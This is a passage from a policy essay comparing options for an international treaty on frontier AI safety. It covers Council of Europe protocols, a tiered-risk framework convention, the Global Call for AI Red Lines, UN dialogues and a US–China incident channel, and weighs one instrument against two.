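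The proposal relies heavily on safety institutes, many of which could not carry it out today. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations shared the usual functions of one. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample of 20 jurisdictions lacked the power to act on its findings. The proposal also concedes that governments may respond only to concrete harm. It therefore recommends starting with measures that countries can adopt on their own, such as security audits, customer checks by cloud companies and incident reporting.

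Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose something much broader. Their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes a general treaty with up to nine protocols, on subjects that include sharing AI's benefits, concentrated power, persuasion and military AI. A safety protocol would come early and sort AI systems by their risk to global public safety:

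- **Negligible risk:** no common rules.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence under common standards.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build the system until better safeguards exist.

When scientists disagree about a system, regulators would rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Article 16 has no such rule. Unlike the conditional treaty, this plan could also cover all three kinds of risk. But competing governments would have to give their most advanced work to one laboratory. That laboratory would have the only copies of the most powerful models, which would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

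Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that the Council of Europe's treaty "potentially applies" to frontier development, but judge existing international efforts insufficient. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention on AI can succeed if it combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. They also advise negotiators to list future protocols in the treaty, with a timetable. The Council of Europe's negotiators adopted the wide scope but left out the list and the timetable.

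Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. More than 300 prominent figures have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The campaigners want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body. They give examples of red lines without endorsing any specific one, and these examples show how hard the prohibitions would be to draft.

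One proposed rule would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them. Taken literally, this might ban publishing the weights of any capable model, because nobody can switch off every copy. Another would prohibit deploying systems that persuade better than human experts if they are used to manipulate large populations. Models have already beaten champion debaters in written debates, so enforcing this rule would depend entirely on proving manipulation.

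The campaign's deadline is now less than a month away, and governments have not agreed on such a treaty. The organisers report that the same six dangers came up in every workshop, including loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation. That is useful evidence of what informed people fear, but workshop participants do not ratify treaties.

Some campaigners prefer a narrower agreement. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that a declaration in Rome in July called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. The Council of Europe could not adopt such a treaty, because defence is outside its remit.

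### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

Every government can take part in the UN's discussions on AI, but these have so far produced no duties for developers. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four subjects on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Tests or limits for frontier models were not among them. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

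The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. The Council is the only UN body that could quickly bind every country, as it did with its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions. NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House's Michael Kratsios warned the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

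In late November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with many abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft covers only non-military AI and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the draft also calls for respect for human rights throughout the lifecycle of AI systems, and the full Assembly will consider it in December. Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against the draft, although they have signed the Convention, which has the same aim. The EU complained that the draft prejudged a separate UN process. The vote suggests that governments can reject a text written by a rival even when they agree with its principle.

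After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel lets one government warn the other about an escaped AI agent, but it does not oblige either to prevent the escape.

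The US and China are closest on testing models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, but it rejects compulsory licensing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise both governments to keep their talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and not to negotiate arms control. That may well be the most they would accept at present, but it would leave out the limit and the verification, which a country cannot provide alone.

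Governments can move much faster after an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of October a treaty requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents was in force. The negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends similar preparation for AI, with "off-the-shelf" treaty texts that already contain red lines, and safety institutes with legal powers to act in a crisis. This is sensible advice for a disaster that people can recover from, but it would not help after an irreversible loss of control.

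| Option | Membership | Trigger | Verification | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the Convention | Parties that ratify it; the US may join the Convention, but China needs an invitation | Compute or capability | Possible for civilian developers | Probably in force in the early 2030s | Binding on states that ratify |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Must include the US and China | Compute, which safety institutes revise | Chip records, remote monitoring, inspections | National measures first; no date for the treaty | Binding, with a duty to pause |
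| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | A core group, eventually every state | Assessed risk, in four tiers | International agency | "As soon as possible" | Binding treaty and protocols |
| Red lines treaty | Willing states first, or all through the UN | Listed uses and behaviours | Independent body | End of 2026, which governments will almost certainly miss | Binding, if adopted |
| UN Dialogue and draft resolution | All UN members | None | None | Next Dialogue in May 2027 | Not binding |
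| US–China channel | Two states | An AI incident | None | Agreed in September 2026 | Political commitment |

### One instrument or two

Supporters of a single instrument can point out that the Council of Europe already has an agreed text, a secretariat, and a procedure for adding protocols. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) notes that the Council can develop standards with global reach because its treaties are open to non-member states. A new treaty would need years of negotiation over matters that the Convention has already settled, such as the definition of an AI system. Villalobos and Maas also warn that separate treaties on separate AI problems could fragment the law.

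Safety measures can themselves threaten people's rights, which is a less obvious reason to keep safety and human rights together. Customer checks by cloud companies create records of who is doing what kind of research. Inspectors may see personal data, and governments could use a licensing system to silence a developer they dislike. A protocol to a human-rights treaty would place these powers under rules on privacy, oversight and remedies from the beginning. A separate treaty would need its own protections, and negotiators from defence ministries might not insist on them.

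Influence on courts is a weaker reason to choose a safety protocol than it seems. A protocol could affect how the European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to life, but so could a separate treaty. In the Swiss climate case, the court drew on the Paris Agreement, a UN treaty.

The Council of Europe also has more legitimacy in some regions than in others. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Convention were Latin American and none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also proposes a single instrument, but under the UN, with annexes that governments would negotiate. Countries left out of the Convention's negotiation would probably find a UN instrument easier to accept.

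Membership is the main reason for having two instruments. The countries that most need to accept limits on frontier models are the United States and China, and China is unlikely to join a European treaty on democracy to get rules on AI systems that escape human control. Rivals have made security agreements without sharing values. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union joined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which did not require members to be democracies.

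The red lines campaign also cites the 1997 ban on landmines, which many states accepted although the largest military powers stayed out. This precedent is less helpful for AI because a country that gives up its mines makes its own fields safer, while a country without a frontier developer has nothing comparable to give up. Such a country can set conditions for access to its market, but it can't prevent a model from escaping its developer's control in California.

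Rights courts and safety inspectors also work differently. A rights court waits for someone to bring a complaint, hears both sides and may take years to rule. A safety inspector has to enter a data centre before anything has gone wrong, understand what the engineers are doing and perhaps stop them the same day. One treaty could provide for both, but it would need separate staff and procedures, and would lose much of the saving from sharing an institution.

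Negotiating the two subjects together could also weaken the rules on both. A government might offer to accept model tests if the others dropped a rule on police surveillance, or to accept rules on discrimination if the others dropped inspections. If the Convention's negotiators had also discussed a pause on frontier training, the governments that resisted strict terms for private companies would probably have asked for more concessions or left.

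The case for a separate treaty is stronger for duties that work only if the leading AI powers accept them, such as a compute limit and its verification. Tests, incident reports and whistleblower protection are useful even if only a few countries adopt them, so a protocol could introduce them without waiting for the United States and China. Under Article 22, European governments could pursue both a protocol and a separate treaty.

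### Present harm and extinction

Many people who work on discrimination, surveillance or labour rights distrust talk of extinction. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the harms of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that companies were already causing. They named worker exploitation, the taking of data and the concentration of power. On this view, a company may welcome a debate about superintelligence because it delays rules on the products it sells today.

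A treaty that applies only above a compute threshold would not protect a family that loses its benefits because of a small, badly designed program. If governments spent the next five years negotiating over the largest models, they could claim to be regulating AI while that program stayed in use.

Safety researchers reply that governments can do both. Cass-Beggs and colleagues write that putting a safety protocol first does not mean it should take precedence over other areas, since governments can pursue several goals at once. They add that humanity must avoid a global catastrophe to enjoy AI's benefits at all. The red lines campaign lists mass surveillance and the manipulation of children alongside loss of control, and Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has signed it. Some measures also serve both causes, since an auditor with proper access to a model can check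 it for racial bias as well as for knowledge of pathogens.

There is some evidence that concern about extinction does not reduce concern about present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The UN's Geneva Dialogue is consistent with this, because its areas of agreement included human rights and children but not frontier safety. Civil-society groups still wanted a more inclusive and rights-based framework at the next meeting, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

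However, the experiments measured public opinion, and officials have limited time to write treaties. CDNET, the Council of Europe's committee on new technologies, already devotes most of its work programme to assessing risks to human rights. If ministers also asked it to draft a protocol on frontier models, it would probably have to delay some of that work unless they gave it more staff. A separate safety treaty with its own negotiators and budget would take less of the committee's time.
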